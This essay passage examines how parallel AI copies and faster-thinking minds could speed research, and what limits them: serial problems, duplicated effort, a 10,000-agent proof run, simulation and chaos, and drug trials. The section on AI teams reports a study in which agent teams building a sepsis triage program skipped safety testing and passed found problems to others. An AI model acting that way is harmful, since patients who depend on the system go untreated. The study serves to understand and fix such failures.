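The critical path depends on the method as well as the problem. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes a chain of 1,023 steps, while adding them in pairs, with all the pairs in each round done at once, takes a chain of ten. A team facing a long chain may therefore be able to shorten it by changing its method, but some problems probably have no method with a shorter chain.

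### Inherently serial problems

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, try to identify these problems. They describe a computation as a network of simple logic units arranged in layers. The number of layers corresponds to the critical path, and the number of units in each layer to the number of workers. A problem counts as parallel if a network of reasonable width can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the input's size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. (A reasonable width is one that grows no faster than some power of the input's size.)

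Nobody has proved that any problem with a reasonable amount of total work is inherently serial. Like most specialists, Liu and colleagues assume that such problems exist. Under that assumption, they prove that even choosing approximately the best actions is inherently serial in certain decision problems where an agent chooses a series of actions and each action changes its situation.

Their other theorem concerns diffusion models such as Mercury 2, which write by refining a draft over and over. If each refinement uses a network with a fixed number of layers, a well-trained diffusion model can solve only problems that a fixed number of layers could solve without repeated refinement, however many refinements it makes one after another. The theorem applies to answers of a fixed size, so it doesn't cover a diffusion model that writes out long reasoning in stages. It does show that a model can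 produce text very quickly without working through a long chain of thought quickly.

The rest is conjecture. Liu and colleagues propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial:

- predicting a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours
- predicting the motion of many bodies
- making a sequence of decisions
- answering mathematical questions

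The case for the first two is strong. Some cellular automata, and some arrangements of colliding billiard balls, can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting them would also be a shortcut for every other computation. The case for mathematics is weaker, because it relies partly on the resemblance between school word problems and chains of arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long line of reasoning did better than a vote among several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. But voting is a poor way to use many minds, because they never see each other's work.

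These classifications also describe the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give an answer that is close enough. An inherently serial problem can also keep many workers busy. A simulation of a million stars has to advance one moment at a time, but 1,000 workers can divide up the stars at each moment, so the critical path, though long, is much shorter than the total work.

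Workers can sometimes shorten a chain of steps by guessing. If each step has two possible results, 1,024 workers could each assume a different set of results for the next ten steps and check all ten at once. One worker will have guessed correctly, so the team advances ten steps at a time and is at most ten times as fast as a single worker. Guessing one more step ahead doubles the number of workers needed.

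### Duplicated effort

In research, parallel workers may also duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing, where a second identical factory doubles output but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

Researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, which economists who study growth call "stepping on toes". In their models, the output of *N* researchers is proportional to *N*^λ, where the exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anyone's work. If it is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast, and 1,000 copies of an AI produce about 32 times as much as one copy. Making one copy 1,000 times faster instead fits 1,000 years of research into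 each calendar year, so its output could rise up to 1,000-fold if nothing else, such as the supply of experiments, holds it back.

| Exponent λ | Output of 1,000 copies, compared with one | Copies needed to match one mind 10 times as fast | Copies needed to match one mind 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times | 100,000 | 10^15 |
| 0.4 | 16 times | 316 | 32 million |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 100 | 1 million |
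| 0.8 | 251 times | 18 | 5,600 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 | 1,000 |

The evidence for any particular exponent is poor. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The estimates also varied with the method. Studies that measured research effort by labour, which is closest to counting copies, tended to give higher values. Forecasters of AI progress often assume 0.4 or 0.5. The output of 1,000 copies is about eight times as high with an exponent of 0.5 as with 0.2.

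Estimates from human research may exaggerate how much AIs would duplicate each other's work. A field that grows quickly has to pay higher salaries and hire less able people, so each extra dollar or researcher adds less even if no two people do the same work. Copies of an AI all have the same ability. But they are also more alike than human researchers, so they are more likely to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The same reasoning applies to a single Einstein thinking a hundred times as fast, because he would have the same blind spots.

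An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how much this similarity can matter. Nine agents chose between services that could complete at most eight of their requests. The agents in some groups all received the same random number, while those in other groups each received a different one. Both kinds of group received the same numbers and prompts overall, and their agents chose each service at nearly the same rates. Yet in two of the models, groups whose members had different numbers wasted much less capacity. Random numbers provided enough variety to help with this simple choice. Giving 1,000 copies different ideas about physics would be harder, though Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

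Trammell also doubts that a power law can hold for very large numbers of researchers. A power law implies that a big enough team could make progress at any speed, but no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. So only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once, though better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let many engineers test their ideas at the same time, and software for coordinating agents lets more of them work on one project.

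AI researchers might raise the limit a lot at first, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know and don't need years of training. Later progress depends on how fast the tools improve. If the tools keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less sharply, or it may settle into steady exponential growth. Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same amount of time and observing when the extra agents begin to repeat each other's work.

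### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used agents to solve one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

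If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole run, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 agent-years, in less than four days. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 tokens a second each if they worked 880,000 hours. That is twelve times the pace of speech and an ordinary speed for a strong model. A single copy writing 848 tokens a second, the speed of the fast DeepSeek session, would have needed almost five years to write as much. On existing hardware, only many copies working at once could do this much thinking in four days.

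The run also limits how long the critical path could have been. At 41 tokens a second, one agent writes about 13 million tokens in 88 hours, and a chain of thought passed from agent to agent could not have been much longer. A person speaking at 150 words a minute would take about 1,080 hours to say that much, just over half a working year. So, given the existing mathematics, the shortest route to a solution was not very long. Most of the difficulty must have been in finding that route, which many minds can search for at the same time.

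The search still had serial stages. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later it collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them on, including to the group that found the proof. Faster agents would have shortened every one of these stages.

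It isn't clear how many of the agents were necessary, since OpenAI did not report a run with fewer. One successful run is compatible with very different gains from adding agents. If 10,000 agents achieve 10,000 times as much as one, a single agent would have needed a century. With an exponent of 0.5, they achieve 100 times as much, and a single agent would have needed a year. With an exponent of 0.2, it would have needed 23 days.

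Mathematics also suits a large team unusually well. OpenAI could ask some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, knowing that at least half of them would fail. A computer can check a proof, so one success was enough and nobody had to reconcile the thousands of other attempts. Translating this proof into a formal language and checking it took another 17 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which works out to at least about $20,000 per agent-year.

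A much smaller team, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, had been working on these equations for longer. Scientific American reports that they spent about a year developing an earlier human approach with the help of language models before showing in August 2026 that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. The number of agents doesn't explain the whole difference between a year and 88 hours, because OpenAI also used a newer and more capable model and started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved such a problem. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

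### What teamwork costs AI agents

A search for a proof can succeed even if almost every agent fails. Most projects can tolerate fewer failures, because the parts have to fit together and somebody has to notice when they don't.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the team, a manager split the job among eight coders, who could not talk to each other.

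The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with two versions of Claude Opus, and at most 5 points lower with two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the complete program for safety problems, and when they found one, they often treated it as somebody else's job. Neither reviewing each other's work nor using a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them.

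This experiment measured which compromise the agents chose, not how long they took or how well they could program. But it shows that a team can miss something that a single mind doing the whole job would have noticed. The same could happen in a research project whose conclusion depends on how a hundred separate results fit together.

Larger teams can also leave most of their members idle. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Each agent worked for a different user and could message the others. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the users achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 12% and 32%. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the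 number acting fell, on average, from almost three to fewer than two.

Again, much of the loss was avoidable. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent, although the largest teams still did not. In another test, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. (The single agent did not get the new instructions.)

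These agents had users with competing interests, so they would probably find it harder to cooperate than 1,000 copies working for one laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues describe mixed results from research on agents with a shared goal. Simulated consulting and software firms staffed by teams of agents got more done than individual agents. But a single agent often matches a team of identical ones, and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, covering 260 configurations, found that coordination made agents less accurate on sequential tasks. We would expect this from the critical path, because a team can divide little of the work on such tasks and still has to spend effort on communication.

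### What speed costs

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated human minds, or "ems", that can run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because the parts of a brain work in parallel and an em can be sped up by dividing it among more processors. One em at 1,000 times human speed would then cost about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed. Hanson expects typical ems to run at around 1,000 times human speed, and ems with physical jobs to run at speeds that match their machines.

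Hanson also expects managers to run faster than their subordinates. This would be worth paying for when managers' decisions are on the critical path. If 1,000 ems often have to wait for one manager's decision, making the manager ten times as fast adds less than 1% to the cost of running the team and removes 90% of the waiting. But different speeds also divide people. The slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, as Sandberg notes, so fast minds have a reason to deal mainly with each other. Sandberg cites Hanson's prediction that society would stratify by speed as an extreme example.

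Hanson's assumption about cost does not hold for today's language models, because a single copy stops getting faster after a few dozen chips. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* points out that a company with twice the computing power can double its output by running twice as many copies. But no amount of money would buy one copy that runs 1,000 times as fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) projects many millions of copies within a few years, assuming that developers use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones.

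Smaller increases in speed are for sale, and a rough calculation shows when they are worth the price. In tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 216 tokens a second for a single request and 40 a second for each of 64 simultaneous requests. At those speeds, an owner could run 64 copies, or one copy that is 5.4 times as fast. By the economists' formula, 64 copies produce 64^λ times as much as one copy at the same speed, which equals 5.4 when λ is 0.41. The 64 copies are the better choice if λ is higher than that, and the single fast copy is better if it is lower. For example, the 64 copies produce eight times as much as one when λ is 0.5, but only 2.3 times as much when it is 0.2. The faster test used a newer chip, so on identical hardware the 64 copies would also be the better choice at somewhat lower values of λ.

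An owner could choose speeds task by task, using fast copies for the steps that hold up other work and slower, cheaper copies for work that can be done in parallel.

Speed may matter more than the number of copies for the first human-level AI. Forethought considers the possibility that this AI will have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. If much of that extra thinking consists of separate attempts, they can run on many machines at once and still produce an answer quickly. If each step depends on the one before, a question that takes an expert an hour would take the AI about four months at 3,000 seconds per second of human thought, however many copies were running.

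## Simulations that run faster than the events they describe

A chemist who thinks 1,000 times as fast as other people still has to wait a week for a week-long experiment. A simulation that could predict the result in a minute would let the chemist move on to the next idea almost a week sooner. Simulation helps a fast thinker more than a slow one, because a fast thinker would otherwise spend a larger share of the time waiting.

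People usually simulate in a loop. They propose a design, simulate it, score the result, revise the design and try again. Suppose each round takes *h* hours of thinking at human speed and *w* hours of waiting for a result. In *D* hours, a mind that thinks *s* times as fast as a person can complete

*D* / (*h*/*s* + *w*) rounds

With an hour of thinking per round and thirty days of nonstop work, this gives:

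| How long each test takes | Rounds at human speed | Rounds at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One week (a physical experiment) | 4 | 4 |
| One hour | 360 | 719 |
| One minute | 708 | about 41,000 |
| One second | 720 | about 563,000 |

The fast mind gains nothing from its speed when each experiment takes a week. It completes only twice as many rounds as a person when each simulation takes an hour, but 58 times as many when each takes a minute.

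The extra rounds help more when each result reveals more about the untested designs. If one design in a million works, the search will take about a million rounds when a failure gives no clue about the others, but twenty rounds are enough when each result rules out half of the remaining designs.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, show how much a search can achieve when each round provides information about how to improve the next. They used GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, to look for the starting conditions that would have produced the most accurate forecast. Their program ran a forecast, measured its error against the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions and ran it again. Because GraphCast is a neural network, the program could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting conditions would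 affect the error. The longest searches adjusted roughly ten million numbers in about 575 rounds and four hours on one chip, which blind trial and error could not have done.

In a larger set of shorter searches, the adjusted starting conditions cut the error of ten-day forecasts by an average of 86%. Forecasters can't use the method as it stands, because the program needs data on the later weather to score each attempt. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at best. Much of the original gain must have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults. A search that runs thousands of rounds on one simulator therefore risks finding designs that work only in that simulator.

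The same kind of search can help find out what could happen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would make it turn west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The search produced a storm with a path similar to Sandy's and a lower central pressure. Emergency planners could study such a storm without waiting for a real one.

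### Simulation in the mind

People also run simulations in their heads. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews the research on how experts do it. An experienced firefighter usually recognises a situation and knows what to do. In an unfamiliar one, the firefighter might imagine attaching a rescue harness in different places and consider whether each would put a dangerous force on the person being rescued. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, such simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps.

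One of Klein's experts, a professor, predicted how the Polish economy would react to the end of socialism. He considered only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and his forecast was fairly accurate. But he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, probably because the government was less willing to close unproductive factories than it had said. Running the same mental simulation a thousand times would not have corrected this error, because he needed information about the government that he got by watching what happened.

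Sotala expects AI to run much larger mental simulations than people can. He cites a forecasting tournament organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors. Sotala takes this as a sign that a modest improvement in simulation can greatly improve predictions.

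This is mainly evidence about better forecasters. A mind that is only faster would still struggle to consider more than a few causes at once, though it could write the others down or build a computer model. But more time would probably improve some of what superforecasters do. One of them had to predict whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first read about whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then listed the ways it could have got there and looked for evidence on each. A machine with subjective weeks to spend on every question could do a lot of this patient, wide reading.

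Experts also need feedback to improve. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but intelligence analysts often never do. Sotala points out that old records can provide feedback too. Chess players improve by guessing each move in a grandmaster's game before looking at it, and an AI could test its understanding of people on the vast record of online conversations. A fast mind could get through such records quickly. Sotala accepts that an AI would probably need new experiments for subjects such as physics.

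### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting is an unusually good source of evidence about separate simulation programs, because people can soon check each forecast against the real weather. A physics-based weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water. A learned model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in about forty years of past weather. It is a surrogate model, which is a fast learned approximation of a slower simulation or experiment.

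WeatherNext 2, a learned model from Google, produces a fifteen-day forecast in just under a minute on one chip, about 21,600 times as fast as the weather itself (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025). A physics-based forecast takes hours on a supercomputer, according to Google's *WeatherNext 2*. The speed gap is smaller at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), where the learned model is ten times as fast as the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to Kocsis and Baran's *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026).

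Learned weather models now predict some things better than physics-based models and others worse. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of record heat in 2022. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see the range of possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than anything in ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a learned model. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to a similar level, but WeatherNext 2 still estimated the probability of records more accurately.

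Wind is harder for learned models to predict. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the same Google model predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based model did, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's learned and physics-based models at more than 9,000 weather stations, and the physics-based one predicted wind speed substantially better before statistical correction. This may be partly because its grid squares are about 9 kilometres across, compared with about 30 for the learned model.

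### Proteins and robot hands

Simulating a protein is far slower than simulating the weather. Atoms vibrate so fast that a physics-based simulation has to advance a few femtoseconds at a time. One graphics processor can simulate roughly a microsecond of a small protein's motion in a day, about 86 billion times slower than the protein moves. Chemists still find these simulations useful because they can't watch the individual atoms in an experiment. But some important changes of shape take a millisecond, which would take the same processor almost three years to simulate.

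BioEmu, a learned model that Microsoft released in 2025, generates shapes that a protein is likely to take without simulating the motion between them. It can produce thousands of shapes an hour on one processor. Its error in the energy difference between two shapes is around one kilocalorie per mole, which changes the estimate of how often the protein takes one shape rather than the other by about a factor of five. That may be accurate enough to suggest where a drug could bind, but BioEmu doesn't predict how long a change of shape takes.

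The slow simulations also had to be run first to train BioEmu. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, which would have taken the single processor in this example almost 550 years to compute.

Robots can practise in simulation. In 2019, OpenAI trained a neural network to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, giving it about 13,000 years of simulated practice in several months by running thousands of simulated hands at once. The programmers could not measure the real hand's friction and stiffness exactly, so they varied these properties at random in the simulation. The network therefore had to learn movements that worked in all the variations. With the real hand, it solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes, but only 20% of the hardest ones.

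Robots have improved a good deal since then, but the method is still instructive because it makes up for missing measurements with extra computing, which a fast thinker could have plenty of. It works only if the real friction and stiffness fall within the range the programmers try and the simulation includes every effect that matters.

### A simulator has to keep up with its user

To a mind thinking at 1,000 times human speed, a simulation that runs 100 times faster than the events it describes would seem ten times slower than the real events seem to a person. In general, a simulation's apparent speed is its speed relative to the events it simulates, divided by the user's speed-up factor.

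| Simulation | Speed relative to the real events | How it seems at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen days of weather in one minute | 21,600 times as fast | 22 times faster than life |
| Fifteen days of weather in three hours | 120 times as fast | 8 times slower than life |
| One microsecond of protein motion in a day | 86 billion times slower | 86 trillion times slower than life |

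At 1,000 times human speed, the one-minute forecast would take almost 17 subjective hours and the three-hour forecast about four subjective months. Ordinary computers would seem slow too. A processor that completes three billion cycles a second would complete three million per subjective second, about as many as a home computer did around 1980. At a million times human speed, a program that compiles in thirty seconds would take nearly a subjective year.

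Whether this becomes a problem depends on why the mind is fast. If all chips get faster, the simulator speeds up along with the mind. If the mind gets faster through better software or specialized chips, the simulator falls behind unless somebody improves it too.

While a simulation runs, a fast mind could prepare more designs and test them on separate chips. With an hour of human-speed thinking per design and a one-minute simulation, it could prepare about 17 designs per minute. Over thirty days it could test 720,000 designs instead of 41,000. But it would have to prepare each batch without knowing how the previous one turned out, so the length of a simulation would still limit how many revisions could build on earlier results.

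### How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error *δ* grows by a factor of e in a time *τ*, and the largest acceptable error is *ε*, a prediction remains useful for about

*T* = *τ* ln(*ε*/*δ*)

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) calls *T* the horizon of predictability. Making the initial error ten times smaller adds *τ* ln 10, or about 2.3*τ*, to the horizon, however small the error already is. Making it 1,000 times smaller adds only three times as much.

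Angelidis and colleagues work through a simple example, the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

On average, each step doubles the error, so each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 steps to the prediction. A computer that stores 16 digits can follow the true sequence for about 53 steps, and one that stores 1,000 digits can follow it for about 3,300. A fast machine with plenty of memory can handle the extra digits, and for this particular rule, it can also use a method that stops rounding errors from building up. But weather forecasters, unlike the user of this rule, have to measure their starting values, and faster thinking doesn't make their instruments more precise.

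*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) estimates that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful up to about ten days ahead. Reducing the error in the starting conditions tenfold would extend this by up to five days, but by much less for small events such as thunderstorms. Other researchers questioned the methods behind this estimate, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends it.

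According to the formula, if each tenfold reduction in error adds five days, errors double about every 1.5 days. Reducing the error to a hundredth would extend useful forecasts to 20 days, and reducing it to a thousandth would extend them to 25. But the atmosphere seems to be less predictable than this. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes simulations in which even perfect starting conditions would add only four to five days. Reducing the error by 90% achieves nearly all of this gain.

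The likely reason is that small errors grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of one gust can double much faster than an error in the position of a whole storm. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that this can make the horizon strictly finite. Suppose the growth rate is *a*/*δ*^β, where *a* and β are positive constants, so that the rate rises as the error shrinks. The time for an error to grow from *δ*₀ to *ε* is then

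*T* = (*ε*^β − *δ*₀^β) / (*a*β)

As the initial error approaches zero, this time approaches but never exceeds *ε*^β/(*a*β). If β is 1, halving the error halves the time it takes to double. If the last doubling before the forecast fails takes a day, the one before it takes twelve hours and the one before that six. All the doublings together take less than two days, however small the first error was. The same sum explains why a speed explosion finishes in finite time.

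In their longest searches, Vonich and Hakim found starting conditions from which GraphCast had some skill for at least 33 days, which seems to contradict such limits. But according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), learned weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. The models' training data leave out small, fast movements of air, so the models learn the usual effect of those movements but not how errors spread from them. One version of Pangu-Weather advances 24 hours at a time and makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In another version, which advances one hour at a time, errors grow much faster and forecasts are useful for only two days.

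Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a model to run the weather backwards, and its results were useful up to 6.5 days back. A physics-based simulation can't do this, because friction smooths out differences that the reversed simulation would have to restore, and tiny errors quickly overwhelm it. A learned model can therefore forecast well without fully obeying the physics, so GraphCast's 33 days don't show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time for a forecast, either.

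Simulations can still give probabilities when they can't predict a single outcome. If an event has a 10% chance, an estimate from fifty independent runs will typically be off by about four percentage points, and one from 50,000 runs by about 0.13 points. A thousand times as much computing therefore makes the estimate about thirty times as precise. But if the model itself gives the event the wrong probability, extra runs will only bring the estimate closer to that wrong value.

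### Outside the data

A surrogate model can also fail when conditions differ from those it learned from. Between 2020 and 2024, Pangu-Weather generally predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did poorly on rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

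Wessel and colleagues argue that many reported failures by learned models on extreme weather come from unfair comparisons. Developers often train a learned model to minimise its average squared error, so its best single forecast is an average over possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them. Researchers have then compared this forecast with a single run of a physics-based model, which can produce an extreme by chance. When Wessel and colleagues compared whole sets of forecasts, the learned models did better on record heat.

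This is a strong reply for temperature, but it doesn't show that learned models can predict any unprecedented event. A record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so a global model may have learned from many similar cases. Fairer comparisons also don't remove every weakness, since the models still underestimated cyclone winds.

Learned weather models also depend on earlier physics. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) notes that most of them train on records made by combining observations with physics-based simulations. No such records exist for a future climate, so developers would probably need physics-based simulations to supply the training data. A fast thinker entering a new field might have neither records nor a reliable slow simulator. Sandberg warns that fast decisions aren't necessarily better, because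 they may rest on very little data.

### Cells and societies

The lack of measurements is especially serious in simulations of living cells. In 2012, a team at Stanford University published the first computer model of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. The bacterium has only 525 genes, but the team had to collect more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. In 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a particular gene.

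Simulating one division of a bacterium took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real cell takes to divide. A mind at 1,000 times human speed would wait more than a subjective year for each run. Faster hardware or a surrogate model could shorten the wait, but neither would provide reaction rates that nobody had measured. Human cells have about forty times as many genes as the bacterium, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of genes.

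A fast mind could still make good use of an incomplete model. It could vary each unknown quantity, find out which ones change the prediction most, and ask a laboratory to measure those first. If only fifty out of thousands of unknowns made a real difference, this would save a great deal of work, though the laboratory would still have to make those fifty measurements.

Societies are even harder to simulate, because people respond to predictions. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Researchers also can't rerun a country's history to see what would have happened otherwise.

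In 2024, a team led by Stanford researchers tried to simulate individual people with a language model. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive for questions about attitudes, but it doesn't show that 1,000 simulated people could predict how a real crowd or market would behave. The interviews also provided information about the participants that the model could not have worked out.

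Sotala discusses broader doubts about whether history can be predicted. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how. The AI researcher Neil Lawrence makes the related argument that uncertainty builds up the further ahead one tries to predict, until more computing power no longer helps.

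Sotala accepts that these limits are real but doubts that people are close to them. Tetlock's superforecasters did better than professional intelligence analysts, even though only the analysts had access to secret information. An AI also wouldn't have to predict everything. It might fail to foresee a terrorist attack and still be the first to work out how governments would respond. Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction don't meaningfully restrict what AI could do in practice.

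That conclusion is too strong for plans that depend on events years away, but it is more convincing for a mind that can keep revising its plans. At 1,000 times human speed, the mind would have almost three subjective years to reconsider between one day's news and the next. Its long-range forecasts might be no better than a person's, but it would have far longer to prepare for each likely outcome.

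## What does not speed up when thinking does

When no simulation is accurate enough, a fast mind has to run the real experiment and wait for the result like everyone else. Its speed advantage shrinks as waiting takes up more of the project.

### Developing a drug

Drug companies have published figures on how long each stage of their work takes. Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, put the total for a typical new drug at 13.5 years. Their figures don't separate thinking from other work, so the split in this table is a guess:

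| Stage | Years in total | Thinking (assumed) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three phases of trials in people | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whole project | 13.5 | 4 | 9.5 |

At ten times human speed, the four years of thinking take about five months. The drug arrives after 9.9 years, so the project is 1.36 times as fast. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes a day and a half and the drug arrives after 9.5 years, which is 1.42 times as fast. Going from ten to 1,000 times human speed saves less than five months.

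Even on a more generous guess, the project would be only just over twice as fast. If perfect simulators replaced all the laboratory work before the trials, and regulators used fast machines too, seven of the 13.5 years would count as thinking. A machine at 1,000 times human speed would still need the 6.5 years of trials, because patients have to enrol, take the drug and live with it long enough for a difference to appear.

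These figures cover one successful drug, but most drugs fail. Paul and colleagues put the chance of success at 54% in the first phase of trials, 34% in the second, 70% in the third and 91% at approval, which multiply to about 12%. A company that tested one candidate after another would therefore spend thirty years on average on trials and approval for each success. If choosing better molecules doubled the second-phase success rate, the average would fall to about eighteen years, although no single trial would be shorter. Extra thinking may therefore achieve more by improving the choice of what to test than by speeding up the work between tests. But many drugs fail in the second phase because they do not work in people, and the existing data may not be enough to predict that.

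Companies also test many drugs at once. If fast machines designed ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough patients and clinics to test them all, the world would get ten times as many new drugs a year, though the first of them would take almost a decade to arrive.

The development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little of a project the thinking can be. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. If the design had taken two minutes instead of two days, the vaccine would have arrived two days sooner. (The design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses.)

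The same case shows that waiting can be shortened without faster thinking, though here it required money and an emergency. The wait was eleven months instead of the usual decade because the trial phases overlapped, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the virus was so common that a trial with 30,000 volunteers soon recorded enough infections to compare the groups.

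### The dispute over thinking and experiments

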